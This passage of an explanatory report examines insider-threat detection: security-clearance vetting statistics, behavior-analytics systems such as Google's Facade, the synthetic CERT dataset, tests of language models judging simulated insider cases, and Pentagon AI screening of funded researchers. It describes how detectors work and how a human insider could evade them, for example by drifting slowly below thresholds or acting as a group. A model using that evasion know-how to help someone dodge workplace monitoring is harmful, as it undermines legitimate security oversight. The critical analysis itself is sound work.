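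GAO could not check whether the case records were accurate, so the real errors may be larger. ODNI officials told GAO that they used the data to assess progress only on speed. In July 2026, GAO was still pressing ODNI to act on personnel vetting (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*).

In fiscal 2020, DCSA reviewers checked the decisions in 1 percent of national security cases and approved 97.3 percent of them. Such a review can show only whether adjudicators applied the rules properly. It also provides little evidence about denials. A 1 percent sample of that year's initial investigations and reinvestigations would contain about 7,850 cases, and at a denial rate of 0.22 percent, only about 17 would be denials. The reviewers could have disagreed with all 17 and still approved more than 97 percent of the sample.

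### AI and the small decisions

DCSA has automated parts of this work for years. By fiscal 2020 it was using fixed rules to adjudicate some cases electronically and working toward machine learning. In June 2026 an agency official said advanced AI could cut parts of vetting from months to hours, according to Government Executive.

The small decisions that the agency wants AI to make before a human sees the file might include whether two records refer to the same person, whether a debt is still open, or whether a questionnaire answer conflicts with a court file. This is a sensible use of AI because each decision is easier to check than a judgment about loyalty, and an applicant can correct a wrong record. But small errors accumulate. If a file requires 50 decisions and the software gets each right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 40 percent of files will contain at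 least one error. At 99.9 percent accuracy, about 5 percent will. Many of these errors will be harmless. If the software wrongly attributes a debt to an applicant, she can dispute it and the reviewer can catch the error, but nobody is likely to dispute the omission of a real debt.

A more ambitious system would learn from past cases to recommend a decision. It is unclear whether DCSA has built one. The agency decides hundreds of thousands of cases a year, and each is labeled with the adjudicator's decision. A model trained on these labels would learn to predict that decision, but would have no direct evidence about who later betrayed secrets.

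On the fiscal 2021 figures, a model trained on past clearance decisions could be right 99.8 percent of the time by approving everyone. If its developers corrected for this by giving denials more weight, it would probably learn mainly to recognize debt. The 37 known spies would be labeled as approvals in the data unless someone relabeled them, and even then the model would learn very little from 37 cases among millions.

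The labels also reflect quirks of the system that produced them. A model trained on data from several agencies could learn that FBI applicants are almost never denied, when the FBI has already rejected the weaker ones. Developers would have to label people who withdrew after a preliminary letter as approvals, denials or missing data, and each choice would teach the model something different. A model trained on first decisions would copy denials that judges later reversed. It could also become outdated as behavior and policy change. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals reviewed more than twice as many cases involving illegal drugs in 2022 as in 2021, and many concerned marijuana, which more states had legalized.

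Such a model could still help make decisions more consistent. If it predicts approval with high confidence and the adjudicator proposes a denial, a second adjudicator could review the case before the letter goes out. For this use, the model only has to predict how officials usually decide, which it can learn from the data.

Continuous vetting could supply better labels, because it records what happens to people after officials approve them. A model could then learn which facts in an application precede an arrest, bankruptcy or security violation. Rejected applicants would still have no recorded outcomes, but conditional eligibility could partly fill that gap, since it gives access to some people whom DCSA would otherwise have rejected. If they got into no more trouble than other cleared employees, that would be evidence that the guidelines are too strict in such cases. The data would reveal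 little about espionage, since only one or two known spies a year start out with a clearance.

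## Detecting insiders from computer activity

Continuous vetting relies on records from courts, banks and the police. An employer's own computers provide far more detail, because they log what every employee does on them all day. Vendors call software that searches these logs for insiders "behavior analytics". The logs may record an insider's theft, but nearly everything else in them is ordinary work.

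### From logs to alerts

A typical detector groups records of log-ins, files, USB drives, websites and emails into user-days, each covering one employee's activity on one day. It then turns each user-day into numbers, such as how many files the employee copied and how often they logged in after hours.

The detector also needs a profile of normal behavior, and one way to build it is from the employee's own past. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running average in which the latest observation counts for 8 percent and all earlier ones together count for 92 percent. The system scores new activity by its distance from that average, divided by the employee's usual variation. An employee who normally copies 20 files, give or take 5, and now copies 50 scores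 6, the highest score allowed. Such profiles take time to build. Patrick Reidy, then the FBI's chief information security officer, recommended at least six months of data before attempting any detection, according to Dark Reading's *5 Lessons From The FBI Insider Threat Program* (2013).

When an employee changes jobs, comparing her activity with her own past will raise an alarm, so many detectors also compare her with her peers. Google's system, Facade, relies mainly on the peer comparison and does not read the documents that employees use. When an employee uses a document, database table or internal website, Facade compares the people who have used it before with the people who share her meetings, code reviews, managers and budget unit. If the two groups have little in common, her access gets a high score.

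Facade's developers had almost no examples of real insiders, so they trained it on ordinary records and on invented ones made by swapping people. If Alice opened a chip design and Bob opened a payroll table, the training data would also include invented events in which Alice opened the payroll table and Bob opened the chip design. By learning to tell real events from invented ones, the model learns which kinds of employees use which kinds of files. A file that few people open does not get a high score when its regular users open it.

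The security office decides how many alerts its analysts can review. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that Google's analysts would review the ten highest-ranked people each day. Such a limit controls the workload but does not make the alerts more accurate, and the analysts receive ten names even on days when no insider is active.

Some detectors also adjust the threshold for each person. In Kausar and colleagues' system, an employee becomes harder to flag after a false alarm and easier to flag after a confirmed one. This reduces repeated false alarms about innocent people with unusual working habits, but an insider whom analysts wrongly clear also becomes harder to flag.

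### Unusual is not the same as malicious

An anomaly score measures only how far someone's behavior departs from a pattern. An employee who copies hundreds of files may be stealing them, preparing for an audit, or taking over a colleague's project.

Glasser and Lindauer, in *Bridging the Gap*, use USB drives to illustrate the difference between unusual and malicious behavior. Software can reliably find the employees in the top 0.1 percent for USB use, but those employees may not be more likely to be malicious. A company with 10,000 employees always has ten people in the top 0.1 percent, even if every employee is loyal.

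An insider's behavior may also look normal. Reidy described insiders as "authorized users doing authorized things for malicious purposes", and said that none of the espionage cases the FBI had reviewed, which spanned more than 20 years, required hacking tools. An engineer who steals the designs she works on every day may open the same files as usual. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade cannot detect this kind of theft, and Google relies on other defenses against it.

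Insiders can also change their behavior slowly. Greitzer and Ferryman, in *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools*, warn that an insider can stay below the threshold and gradually train a detector to accept abnormal behavior as normal. The running average described above absorbs about half of any lasting change within eight observations.

Comparing an event with other people's activity can remove some false alarms. Facade discards a suspicious event if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, because they probably shared a business reason. Without this rule, analysts checking requests to internal websites and services would have to review more than 20 times as many innocent events before reaching an attack. The rule relies on insiders acting alone, so it could hide a group working together.

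### Counting days, people and events

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees who each work 250 days a year, and its detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent user-days. The company has 2.5 million user-days a year, so it gets 2,500 false alarms, or ten every working day.

The number of people these alarms affect depends on how often the same employees are flagged repeatedly. If each day's errors are independent, an innocent employee has a 0.999^250, or 78 percent, chance of going the whole year without being flagged. The other 22 percent, about 2,200 people, are flagged at least once. But errors are rarely independent, because an employee whose work looks unusual one day will probably do similar work the next.

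| How the 2,500 false alarms fall | Innocent people flagged during the year |
|---|---|
| Independently | About 2,200 (22 percent) |
| On 250 people, ten times each | 250 (2.5 percent) |
| On the same ten people every day | 10 (0.1 percent) |

When a system repeatedly flags the same people, fewer employees are flagged overall, but a few innocent ones, perhaps system administrators, come under constant suspicion. Analysts may also learn to ignore flags on people who are flagged often, which would help any insider among them.

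Repeated screening also affects the chance that a flagged person is an insider. Suppose one of the 10,000 employees is an insider who steals on five days in a year, and the detector flags 80 percent of such days. Over the year it will produce about four true alarms and 2,500 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 630 is real. The insider will almost certainly be flagged at least once, but so will about 2,200 innocent people if errors are independent. A person flagged at least once during the year therefore has only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of being the insider.

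If analysts instead investigate only people with at least three flags, they have a 94 percent chance of including the insider, and they would also investigate about 21 innocent people. This large improvement depends on the errors being independent. If 250 innocent people are flagged ten times each, analysts would investigate all 250.

Google's researchers found that the same people tended to rank high from one day to the next, partly because each daily score covered the previous seven days. So they skipped anyone analysts had reviewed within the past week. Skipping these people uncovered more of the simulated attackers for the same amount of review work.

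Some vendors and papers give a false positive rate per event, which sounds lower still. After removing duplicates, Facade scores about 10 billion events a year. Flagging 1 event in 10,000 would produce about a million alerts a year, or 2,700 a day. Even at 0.0003 percent, Kantchelian and colleagues' headline rate for single events, there would be about 80 a day. A buyer cannot interpret a false positive rate without knowing whether it refers to events, user-days or people.

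### The CERT dataset

Most published detectors have never run on a real workforce. Researchers usually test them on the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University and the company ExactData created for a US Defense Department research program. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that applied machine learning to the dataset.

The dataset is entirely synthetic. Glasser and Lindauer, who worked on it, explain that privacy, legal and business concerns made real employee records hard to use. Their software simulated about 500 days of activity at a large organization. It gave each simulated employee colleagues, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, and linked these to behavior. The team then wrote a few attacks with advice from counterintelligence experts and added them to the data. In one attack, an employee's job satisfaction falls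 after layoffs in his group, and he becomes less punctual and uploads company documents to Dropbox.

Because the makers had no comparable real data, they chose most of the numbers that control the simulated behavior "largely ad hoc". The synthetic data was also much cleaner than the real data that the research program later used. Glasser and Lindauer conclude that the dataset can be used to test whether software detects a defined pattern, but not whether that pattern indicates a real insider. If a detector learns that employees who arrive late steal documents, it may only have learned a rule that the makers wrote into the data.

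The CERT data is simulated, but some authors treat it as real. Kausar and colleagues call it "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and use it to test whether their method works outside their own simulation. Packt's textbook *insider threat detection* wrongly describes CERT's ordinary users as real people from a defense company.

The dataset version also affects what share of the people flagged are insiders. Version 4.2 has 70 insiders among 1,000 users, while version 6.2 has 5 among 4,000. Jurišić and Tomičić found that nearly half of the studies used version 4.2 and less than a quarter used version 6.2. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of insiders and 1 percent of innocent people. Insiders would make up 86 percent of the people it flags on version 4.2, but only 9 percent on version 6.2. If one person in 100,000 were an insider, as in the higher estimate for active spies among people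 with security clearances, insiders would make up 0.08 percent of those flagged.

### Why accuracy and ROC scores flatter a detector

Version 4.2 contains 32,770,222 activities, of which 7,316 are malicious, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). A program that never raised an alarm would therefore classify 99.98 percent of activities correctly.

The accuracy index, which papers in this field call ROC-AUC, avoids this problem because a program that gives everyone the same score gets only 0.5. But it can still make a poor detector look good. The ROC curve shows the share of innocent cases flagged, and 1 percent looks small even though it means 25,000 false alarms in the company with 2.5 million user-days. The index also averages over every threshold, including those no security office would use, such as ones that flag half the staff.

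A precision-recall curve shows what share of alarms are real (precision, or positive predictive value) at each level of recall, or sensitivity. The area under this curve, or PR-AUC, is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the detector finds more of the malicious cases. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC about equal to the base rate, which may be far below 0.5. Like any predictive value, a PR-AUC therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the base rate.

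ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can rank detectors in opposite orders. Kausar and colleagues tested a full version of their system and one that used only email evidence. The full version had a ROC-AUC of 0.776, while the email version scored 0.568, little better than chance. But the email version had a PR-AUC of 0.091, about twice the full version's 0.046. It missed most malicious user-days, but 22.5 percent of its alarms were correct. A security office that could investigate only one or two alerts a day might well prefer the email version.

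Many papers report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale where 1.0 is perfect. *Dataset and Source Code*, the project page for a newer simulated dataset called ChimeraLog, reports that detectors averaged 0.99 on CERT data and 0.83 on ChimeraLog. Kausar and colleagues' full system scored 0.088 on CERT user-days. The gap between 0.088 and 0.99 on versions of one dataset reflects differences in test design more than progress in finding insiders.

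### Fewer false alarms, from 79.72 to 6.32 a day

Kausar and colleagues' main idea is to confirm an alert only when an employee exceeds the threshold and shows at least two distinct kinds of suspicious evidence, so unusual file copying alone is not enough.

The first test used a simulated office with 42 people, eight of them malicious. Confirmed false alarms fell from 33.7 per run with a simpler system to 0.2. But the average time to a confirmed alert rose from 20 to 53 simulation steps, which could give a thief time to finish.

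They then used 252 users from CERT version 4.2, with 76,622 user-days, of which 966 were malicious. False alarms fell from 79.72 a day with the simpler system to 6.32. This is a large improvement, but the simpler system was a very weak starting point because it flagged, on average, more than half of the roughly 151 innocent user-days per calendar day. Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector that looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest, produced 15.08 false alarms a day.

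The new system also missed more insiders. The reported percentages fit a subset containing all 70 of the dataset's insiders. In that subset, the simpler system found all 70, Isolation Forest found 63 and the new system found 57. The new system flagged about 42 of the 182 innocent people, or 23 percent. Its precision was still 58 percent because more than a quarter of the people in the test were insiders. With the same error rates and one insider per 1,000 employees, it would flag about 280 innocent people for each insider caught, more than the 200 or so in the National Research Council's polygraph example.

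The system raised 6.32 false alarms a day, which is 4.2 percent of innocent user-days. If it flagged the same share at a company with 10,000 employees, it would raise about 105,000 false alarms a year.

These results also suggest that false alarms can fall very unevenly across people. In their office simulation, Kausar and colleagues counted a person as detected after one confirmed alarm. If they used the same rule for CERT, about 3,200 false alarms fell on at most 99 people, an average of at least about 32 each. Those people include insiders who were flagged on days when they did nothing wrong. If the errors had been independent, nearly everyone would have been flagged at least once.

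### Short attacks in sparse data

Most hours in an employee's log are empty. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) argues that many detectors therefore learn mainly to recognize inactivity. The paper's system separately records whether each kind of activity occurred in a period and how much of it there was. A neural network learns to compress and then reconstruct normal periods. If it reconstructs a new period badly, that period gets a high anomaly score.

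Beadles and Cain tested the system on version 5.2 of the CERT dataset, which has 99 insiders in four attack scenarios. With 24-hour periods, the PR-AUC for all four scenarios together was 0.775. For one scenario, a sabotage attack that typically lasted 1.4 days, the ROC-AUC was 0.98 but the PR-AUC was only 0.23. When they trained a separate model for short attacks, the PR-AUC for this scenario rose to 0.81. For long attacks, a model using 96-hour periods reached 0.906.

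Matching the detector to the length of the attack therefore helps, but a security office does not know that length in advance. The office could run several detectors at once, but each would add false alarms.

The high scores also come from an easy test. The normal data came mainly from the insiders, before and after their attacks, and not from the other 1,900 or so users. When Beadles and Cain added a small amount of other users' activity (a noise setting of 0.08), the PR-AUC for short attacks fell from 0.752 to 0.572, while scores for long attacks hardly changed. In a real company, nearly all the data would come from other users. Beadles and Cain also weighted the two parts of the score according to what worked best on the test data, which makes the results too favorable. They present the study as an analysis of how detection works, not as evidence that the system is ready for use.

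### Tests with real staff

Researchers can make a test more realistic by adding invented attacks to real records. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues wrote fictional stories about insiders and inserted the resulting computer activity into the records of real users. The attacks in such a test are still fictional, but the false alarms come from real behavior.

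The inserted cases must resemble the background in every way except the one being tested. Greitzer and Ferryman describe a test that broke this rule, in which researchers used word counts to estimate the personalities of 167 people from their emails, and added texts by six notorious people, including the CIA traitor Aldrich Ames, Benedict Arnold and Adolf Hitler. The six had the highest neuroticism scores, but a program could have picked out Arnold because he wrote in the 18th century. Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge the differences in format, culture and era, and present the test as a demonstration of statistical methods.

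Google's test of Facade is much stronger. Fifteen employees volunteered to act as insiders for two weeks, amid the normal activity of a company with more than 100,000 employees. They looked for sensitive information outside their usual work, such as unreleased hardware designs or AI model weights. They chose their own methods and used their existing access, but took no data out of the company. Analysts reviewing ten people a day would have found three or four of the 15.

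That is far better than chance. Ten random reviews a day for two weeks would find, on average, about 0.02 of the 15 attackers. But the system missed at least 11 of them. With so few volunteers, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 55 percent.

Facade's false positive rate of less than 0.01 percent follows directly from its budget of ten people a day out of more than 100,000. A system that picked ten names at random would have the same rate. The more impressive result is that Facade found several attackers within that budget.

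The test also favored Facade in two ways. The volunteers looked for information outside their normal work, which is what Facade detects, and the researchers assumed that an analyst would recognize every attacker they reviewed. In practice, an analyst would have to tell a thief from a curious colleague. Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade uncovered several unknown malicious events within weeks of its launch, but they do not say how many innocent people analysts investigated to find them.

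### Two earlier attempts to predict insiders

The FBI first tried to predict which employees would become insider threats, then turned to detecting unusual behavior. In 2013 Reidy told a security conference that the prediction system had been statistically worse than random.

A system that was reliably worse than chance would be useful, because the FBI could reverse its answers. The FBI's system probably had no predictive power and happened to score below chance on a small number of cases. In Dark Reading's account, Reidy gave no figures for the system or for comparing employees' behavior with a baseline, which he said worked far better. A few months later, after leaving the post, he said information from human resources, such as who was facing discipline or dismissal, was much more valuable than monitoring software, according to Nextgov's *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013).

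Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had built a model from this kind of information. In *Identifying at-Risk Employees*, Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues (2010) chose 12 warning signs that a manager might notice, including disgruntlement, anger, stress and absenteeism. Human resources staff estimated how common each sign was and how much it should count, and the model combined the signs into a risk score.

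To test the model, the researchers wrote 24 imaginary cases and asked nine human resources professionals and one line manager to rank them by risk. The model explained about 60 percent of the variation in these judgments (R² = 0.598), while counting the warning signs explained 25 percent. The judges sometimes disagreed widely, giving one withdrawn and stressed employee scores from 1 to 74 on a scale that ran from 1 to the mid-90s.

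The test shows that software can imitate the judgment of experienced managers, but not that those managers can recognize a future spy. Greitzer and colleagues say in a footnote that the strongest test would be predicting real insider acts, which was beyond the scope of their study.

The researchers' own figures suggest that the model would flag many people. It gave clearly higher scores to people with at least one of the five most serious signs than to those with none, and the researchers suggested that this gap might mark the point for closer monitoring. The human resources staff estimated that each of those signs appears in between 1.9 and 7.5 percent of employees in a given year. If the signs occurred independently, about 800 people on a staff of 4,000 would have at least one. If they overlapped as much as possible, 300 people still would.

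The FBI's later research also gives reason to doubt the judges. Kate Randal, an FBI analyst, blamed the failed prediction system on bad science and said much of the existing research looked only at offenders. The FBI then compared known insiders with employees it assumed were innocent. Disgruntlement and workplace problems distinguished the two groups less well than the FBI had expected, while stress from a divorce was among the stronger signs. The Pacific Northwest judges had ranked disgruntlement second of the 12 signs, stress eighth and personal issues eleventh. Randal gave no numbers either, and the FBI cannot have had many known insiders to study, but its comparison included real ones.

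## Language models that read staff records and messages

Most software that monitors computer activity summarizes an employee's day as numbers. If an engineer copies 400 files on a Friday night, the software can report that this is far above her average. A language model can also read the ticket in which her manager asked her to archive the project, or the message in which she offers the designs to a competitor.

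Language models can read free text and link records from different systems without a programmer specifying each combination in advance. They can also weigh innocent explanations against guilty ones and write up the case for an official to check. OpenAI's reported search for leakers depends on such reading and linking.

These abilities could reduce false positives, because employees often leave an innocent explanation in a message or a ticket. A program that only counts files cannot use that explanation. Most of the evidence on how well models do this comes from simulated companies.

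### One case, from the log to the recommendation

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company in which an employee named Jax is stealing data. On day 19, Jax phones a colleague, Chris, and tricks him into giving up access to his account. Seventeen minutes later, someone logs in as Chris from an unfamiliar Mac at a home internet address. A language model has to work out from the records that Chris is innocent, and it can make errors at every step.

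The log is already misleading because the log-in system identifies people only by the account they used, so it lists Jax's act under Chris's name. The phone call appears separately, under Jax's name.

A model then triages the records, reading seven days at a time and escalating anyone who shows at least two suspicious signs. The unknown device and the home address are enough to escalate Chris. The model can also miss a real theft that is split between two seven-day windows. Jax copies files on one day, compresses them on the next and moves them to a cloud folder on the third. If a new window starts on the third day, the model reads only the last step and may classify it as housekeeping.

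Next, the software gathers a file on Chris for a closer reading. The file includes his full activity record, his Slack messages, the record of the call and definitions of suspicious behaviors. If Jax had used a private phone, the file would be missing the call record, which contains much of the evidence in Chris's favor.

Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that someone else was using Chris's account, because the intruder's Mac and method of confirming the log-in did not match Chris's usual ones, and Chris had carried on with his own work that day. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that Chris's other log-ins that day came from his usual device, but still labelled him suspicious.

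Finally, the model writes a report with a verdict, the evidence, a recommended action and a confidence level. DeepSeek v3.2 described Chris as a victim of social engineering (manipulation by deceit) but gave the verdict "suspicious". An official who reads the whole report could correct this, but one who trusts the verdict might open an inquiry into the victim.

Eight of the ten models that Flynt tested wrongly suspected Chris. The scoring is somewhat harsh, since in a real office "suspicious" would be a defensible verdict until someone had asked Chris about the call. But the test is easier than real work in one way, because the log-in record has a field that links it to the phone call and gives the minutes between them, which an ordinary log-in system would not supply.

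### Two models with the same score

In Flynt's simulation, a conventional program tracks the facts and language models write only the text of messages and emails, so the labels always match what happened. The data cover 51 days and 2,904 records, of which 106 show an insider's behavior. Besides Jax, the insiders are Tasha, a disgruntled employee who reads other departments' tickets and logs in at odd hours, and Jordan, who carelessly leaves a password or key in a code submission. The main scores cover only Tasha and Jax.

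Flynt also measured each model's baseline false positive rate, the share of innocent employees it flagged in records from before the insiders began to misbehave.

| Model | Baseline false positive rate | People escalated | Innocent people suspected in the final verdicts | Verdict score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 | 0.021 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 and five others | 0.021–0.023 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 |
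| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.063 | 5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.813 | 41 | 1 | 0.80 |

All ten models caught both insiders. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B have the same verdict score of 0.80 because each wrongly suspected only Chris in the end. But DeepSeek investigated three people, and Llama investigated 41. Of the 48 innocent employees, DeepSeek investigated one (a baseline rate of 0.021) and Llama investigated 39 (0.813). A buyer who saw only the verdict score could not tell the two models apart, although Llama would read the messages of most of the staff. At a company with 10,000 employees, Llama's rate would mean investigating about 8,100 innocent people.

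Even the best results come from tests on very few people. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 flagged none of the 48 innocent employees in their final verdicts, but a model with an actual false positive rate of 6 percent would also flag none of them about one time in 20. At the larger company, that rate would mean flagging 600 innocent people. Catching two insiders out of two also proves little, since a model that catches only 22 percent of insiders would catch both one time in 20.

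The models also received definitions of the behaviors that Flynt had put into the simulation, but a real insider may do something that nobody has defined.

### Four threats among 385 log entries

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two models three times each on 381 ordinary log entries and four threats.

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-4o |
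|---|---|---|
| Threats caught, out of 4 | 4 in every run | 4 in every run |
| False alarms, out of 381 | 35–42 | 165–174 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were real) | 9–10 percent | 2 percent |
| Accuracy (share of all entries classified correctly) | 89–91 percent | 55–57 percent |

Both models caught every threat but were less accurate than a program that labeled all 385 entries harmless, which would be right 99 percent of the time.

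If only one entry in 100,000 were a threat, Sonnet would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

The study also reports an accuracy index of 0.994 for Sonnet and 0.960 for GPT-4o, which seems inconsistent with so many false alarms. According to the paper, each entry's score depends on its true label as well as on the model's confidence. A confident model could therefore get a high index even when its answers were wrong, so these two figures are not reliable.

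The comparison may favor Sonnet, because the researchers also used it to generate the log messages. Both models read the entries in batches of 32, which did not form connected sequences of events. The study therefore tests whether a model can recognize a suspicious line, such as a command that opens a hidden shell, but hardly tests whether it can link evidence across days and systems.

### Small models and current ones

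GPT-4o came out in 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, and the Claude 4.6 models in Flynt's test in early 2026. Stronger models have been released since then, but no one seems to have published an insider-threat test of them. They may well do better, since Opus cleared Chris when the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models did not.

Some recent papers test older models. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from early 2025. One model reads ten consecutive events from an employee's simulated log and gives 17 risk scores for things like USB use and after-hours activity. Another reads the scores in order and labels each group of ten events as harmless or malicious.

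With the DeepSeek model in both roles, the system flagged 4,490 of 5,161 harmless groups, or 87 percent. When the model could also compare the events with similar ones from the same employee's past, the system flagged 3,447 harmless groups, or 67 percent. But the share of malicious groups it caught also fell, from about 90 percent (calculated from the published scores) to 73 percent.

Alghamdi and colleagues report a best F1 score of 0.64, from a different combination of the two models. Flagging everything would have scored 0.63, because 46 percent of their sample was malicious. They note that precision would be lower on a realistic stream of mostly harmless activity. However, the harmless groups came from insiders' own logs just before and after their attacks, so they may be harder to recognize as harmless than an ordinary employee's activity.

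### What an explanation can tell an analyst

A language model can also detect unusual behavior without anyone asking it to judge whether a person is a threat. Developers train it on written records of ordinary workdays, then score each day by how badly the model predicts that day's text. An alert means only that the text was hard to predict.

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examined such detectors on the simulated CERT data. Each day's text included a profile of the employee, including position and personality, and errors in predicting the profile counted toward the score. When Angdembay counted only the text about behavior, the accuracy index for distinguishing an insider's bad days from the same person's normal days rose from 0.68 to 0.85.

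The profile still affected the result. When Angdembay replaced an employee's profile with someone else's, the same behavior became harder for the detector to predict. Two employees could therefore do the same thing and get different scores. This is sometimes reasonable, because normal behavior depends on the job. But an analyst who sees only the score cannot tell whether it reflects the employee's behavior or profile.

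Researchers sometimes explain an alert by looking inside the model for patterns of activity that are stronger on days with misuse. When Angdembay removed five such patterns from one detector, its predictions of behavior got worse, but no more so on days with misuse than on normal days, so the patterns did not seem specific to misuse. Some of these tests are also fragile, because they compare removing the patterns with a similar change that leaves them in place, and the researcher has to choose how to measure similarity. In 33 of 34 runs, a fairly small but deliberately unfavorable change in that measure eliminated at least 58 percent of the apparent effect.

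A written report is easier to check than a pattern inside a network, because an analyst can look up the records it cites. But it may not accurately explain why the model reached its verdict. Sonnet's report on Chris included the evidence that should have cleared him.

### The Pentagon's plan to vet researchers

The Pentagon wants to use AI to look for ties to China among the academics it funds. The task is similar to screening for insider threats, since software has to read documents about many people and pick out the few who pose a risk. But not all of these academics are insiders, because much of the research is unclassified and meant for publication.

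The plan followed the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025). According to Defense News (2026), the inspector general found that two overseers were not enough to vet 27,000 research awards. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its components to identify and develop automated vetting and continuous monitoring "where practicable" (Department of War, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*). Graham (2026), in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*, reports on similar screening at the Transportation Department.

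Under the decision matrix that the Department of War (2026) issued for these reviews, writing a paper with a Chinese scientist is not enough by itself to deny funding. If a co-author from the past five years belongs to an organization on a government list of prohibited entities, the Pentagon must take steps to reduce the risk. If the proposed research involves working with such an organization, the Pentagon cannot fund it. To apply these rules, a model has to establish who employed the co-author, whether that employer is on a list now, and whether the collaboration continues.

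AI-assisted research has already produced errors of this kind. In 2025, a House committee that used AI tools alleged that the Pentagon had funded 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. Defense News found that the committee's report named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays. The laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The committee also treated a Chinese author's paper as a Pentagon project because the paper cited work funded by the US military.

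Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities compares these errors with those of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges. Investigators had mistaken co-authorship for direct contact and old ties for current ones. Smith warns that AI trained on citation and affiliation data can make the same mistakes.

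Suppose that 27 of the 27,000 awards involve a hidden tie that the rules forbid. A model that catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other awards would flag about 22 real cases and 540 false ones. The model would be useful if two officials checked the 562 flagged awards, which would be far easier than checking all 27,000. If the Pentagon refused funding based on a flag alone, about 25 legitimate projects would lose their money for each forbidden tie found.

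The people Defense News interviewed mostly disagree about how much of the work to automate. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst, would use AI for tasks such as matching names in financial disclosures against blacklists, with people checking the results. David Cattler, who led the clearance agency DCSA until September 2025, expects more from AI because officials face so many duplicate alerts, but he wants people to judge context and intent. Gisela Perez Kusakawa of the Asian American Scholar Forum fears ethnic profiling. The Pentagon does not disclose its criteria, so outsiders cannot estimate how often its screening is wrong. GAO found that five federal research agencies, including the Defense Department, had adopted safeguards against discrimination to varying degrees.

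Better reading also cannot make up for missing documents. About 80 percent of the Air Force transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that could reveal problematic relationships. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had ended more than 80 collaborations after auditing universities, according to the Select Committee on the CCP (*Moolenaar*, 2026). That number does not measure how accurate the vetting was, because ending a collaboration does not show that it was harmful.

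### Could a model investigate every alert?

An optimist can accept the arithmetic of base rates and still expect AI to solve most of the problem. A competent investigator can often clear an innocent employee, but investigators are scarce, and Google's researchers allowed for only ten reviews a day. If a model could investigate as well as a person, an organization could examine every alert thoroughly and clear most innocent people before a manager heard their names. It could also lower its alert threshold and catch more insiders.

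Flynt's results offer some support for this. Llama 3.3 70B first escalated 39 innocent people along with both insiders. The same model then investigated each person, cleared 38 of the innocent people and kept both insiders on the list. In the National Research Council's example, eight spies and 1,598 innocent employees fail the test. If an investigation removed false alarms at Llama's rate and kept all eight spies, about 41 innocent people would remain, or about five for each spy instead of 200. With one spy per 100,000 employees, the same process would still leave about 500 innocent people for each spy.

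But the 38 people were easy to clear, since eight of the other nine models never flagged them. Chris was the only innocent person whose records every model flagged as suspicious, and eight of the ten still reached the wrong conclusion about him after a full investigation. As an organization's first screen improves, more of the remaining false alarms will involve people like Chris, and a second reading of the same records will help less.

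It is also unclear how good human investigators are. Google's researchers assumed that an analyst would recognize every attacker. A model that performed as well as human investigators would save labor, but it would reduce false positives only if investigators are good at clearing innocent people.

An organization could test the optimist's claim by giving every alert over several months to both a model and experienced investigators, with neither seeing the other's conclusions. Some volunteers would act as insiders, as at Google, and others would do suspicious-looking things for legitimate reasons. The organization would then count how many innocent people and how many insiders the model and the investigators each cleared. It would also have to settle the model's instructions beforehand, because wording affects the results. In Flynt's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged one innocent employee in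 the baseline period, but two when its instructions were more conversational.

If the model cleared all of 300 innocent people, its true error rate on innocent people would probably be below 1 percent. Showing that it rarely clears insiders would be harder. Even if it recognized all 15 volunteers in a test the size of Google's, it might clear up to 18 percent of insiders like them. Real spies could be cleared more often, because they have more reason to prepare a cover story.

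### When the records hold no trace of intent

Suppose 21 employees copy the same project's files in the same week. One plans to sell them and the other 20 need them for work, but all 21 leave the same records. Any person or model judging by those records alone has to treat all 21 alike. If all are flagged, only 1 of the 21 flags is correct, and if all are cleared, the thief is missed. A more capable model cannot improve on this, because the records don't contain the information that separates the thief from the others.

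Messages sometimes do contain that information, and a thief who discusses a sale on a company account may be easy for a language model to find. Insiders who know that software reads their messages will be more careful. In Flynt's simulation, Tasha's messages become bitter, while Jax keeps a deliberately neutral tone. The models could still catch Jax because he copies files in bulk and emails data to a personal address. An engineer who opens only the designs she needs for her work and photographs the screen leaves no such records.

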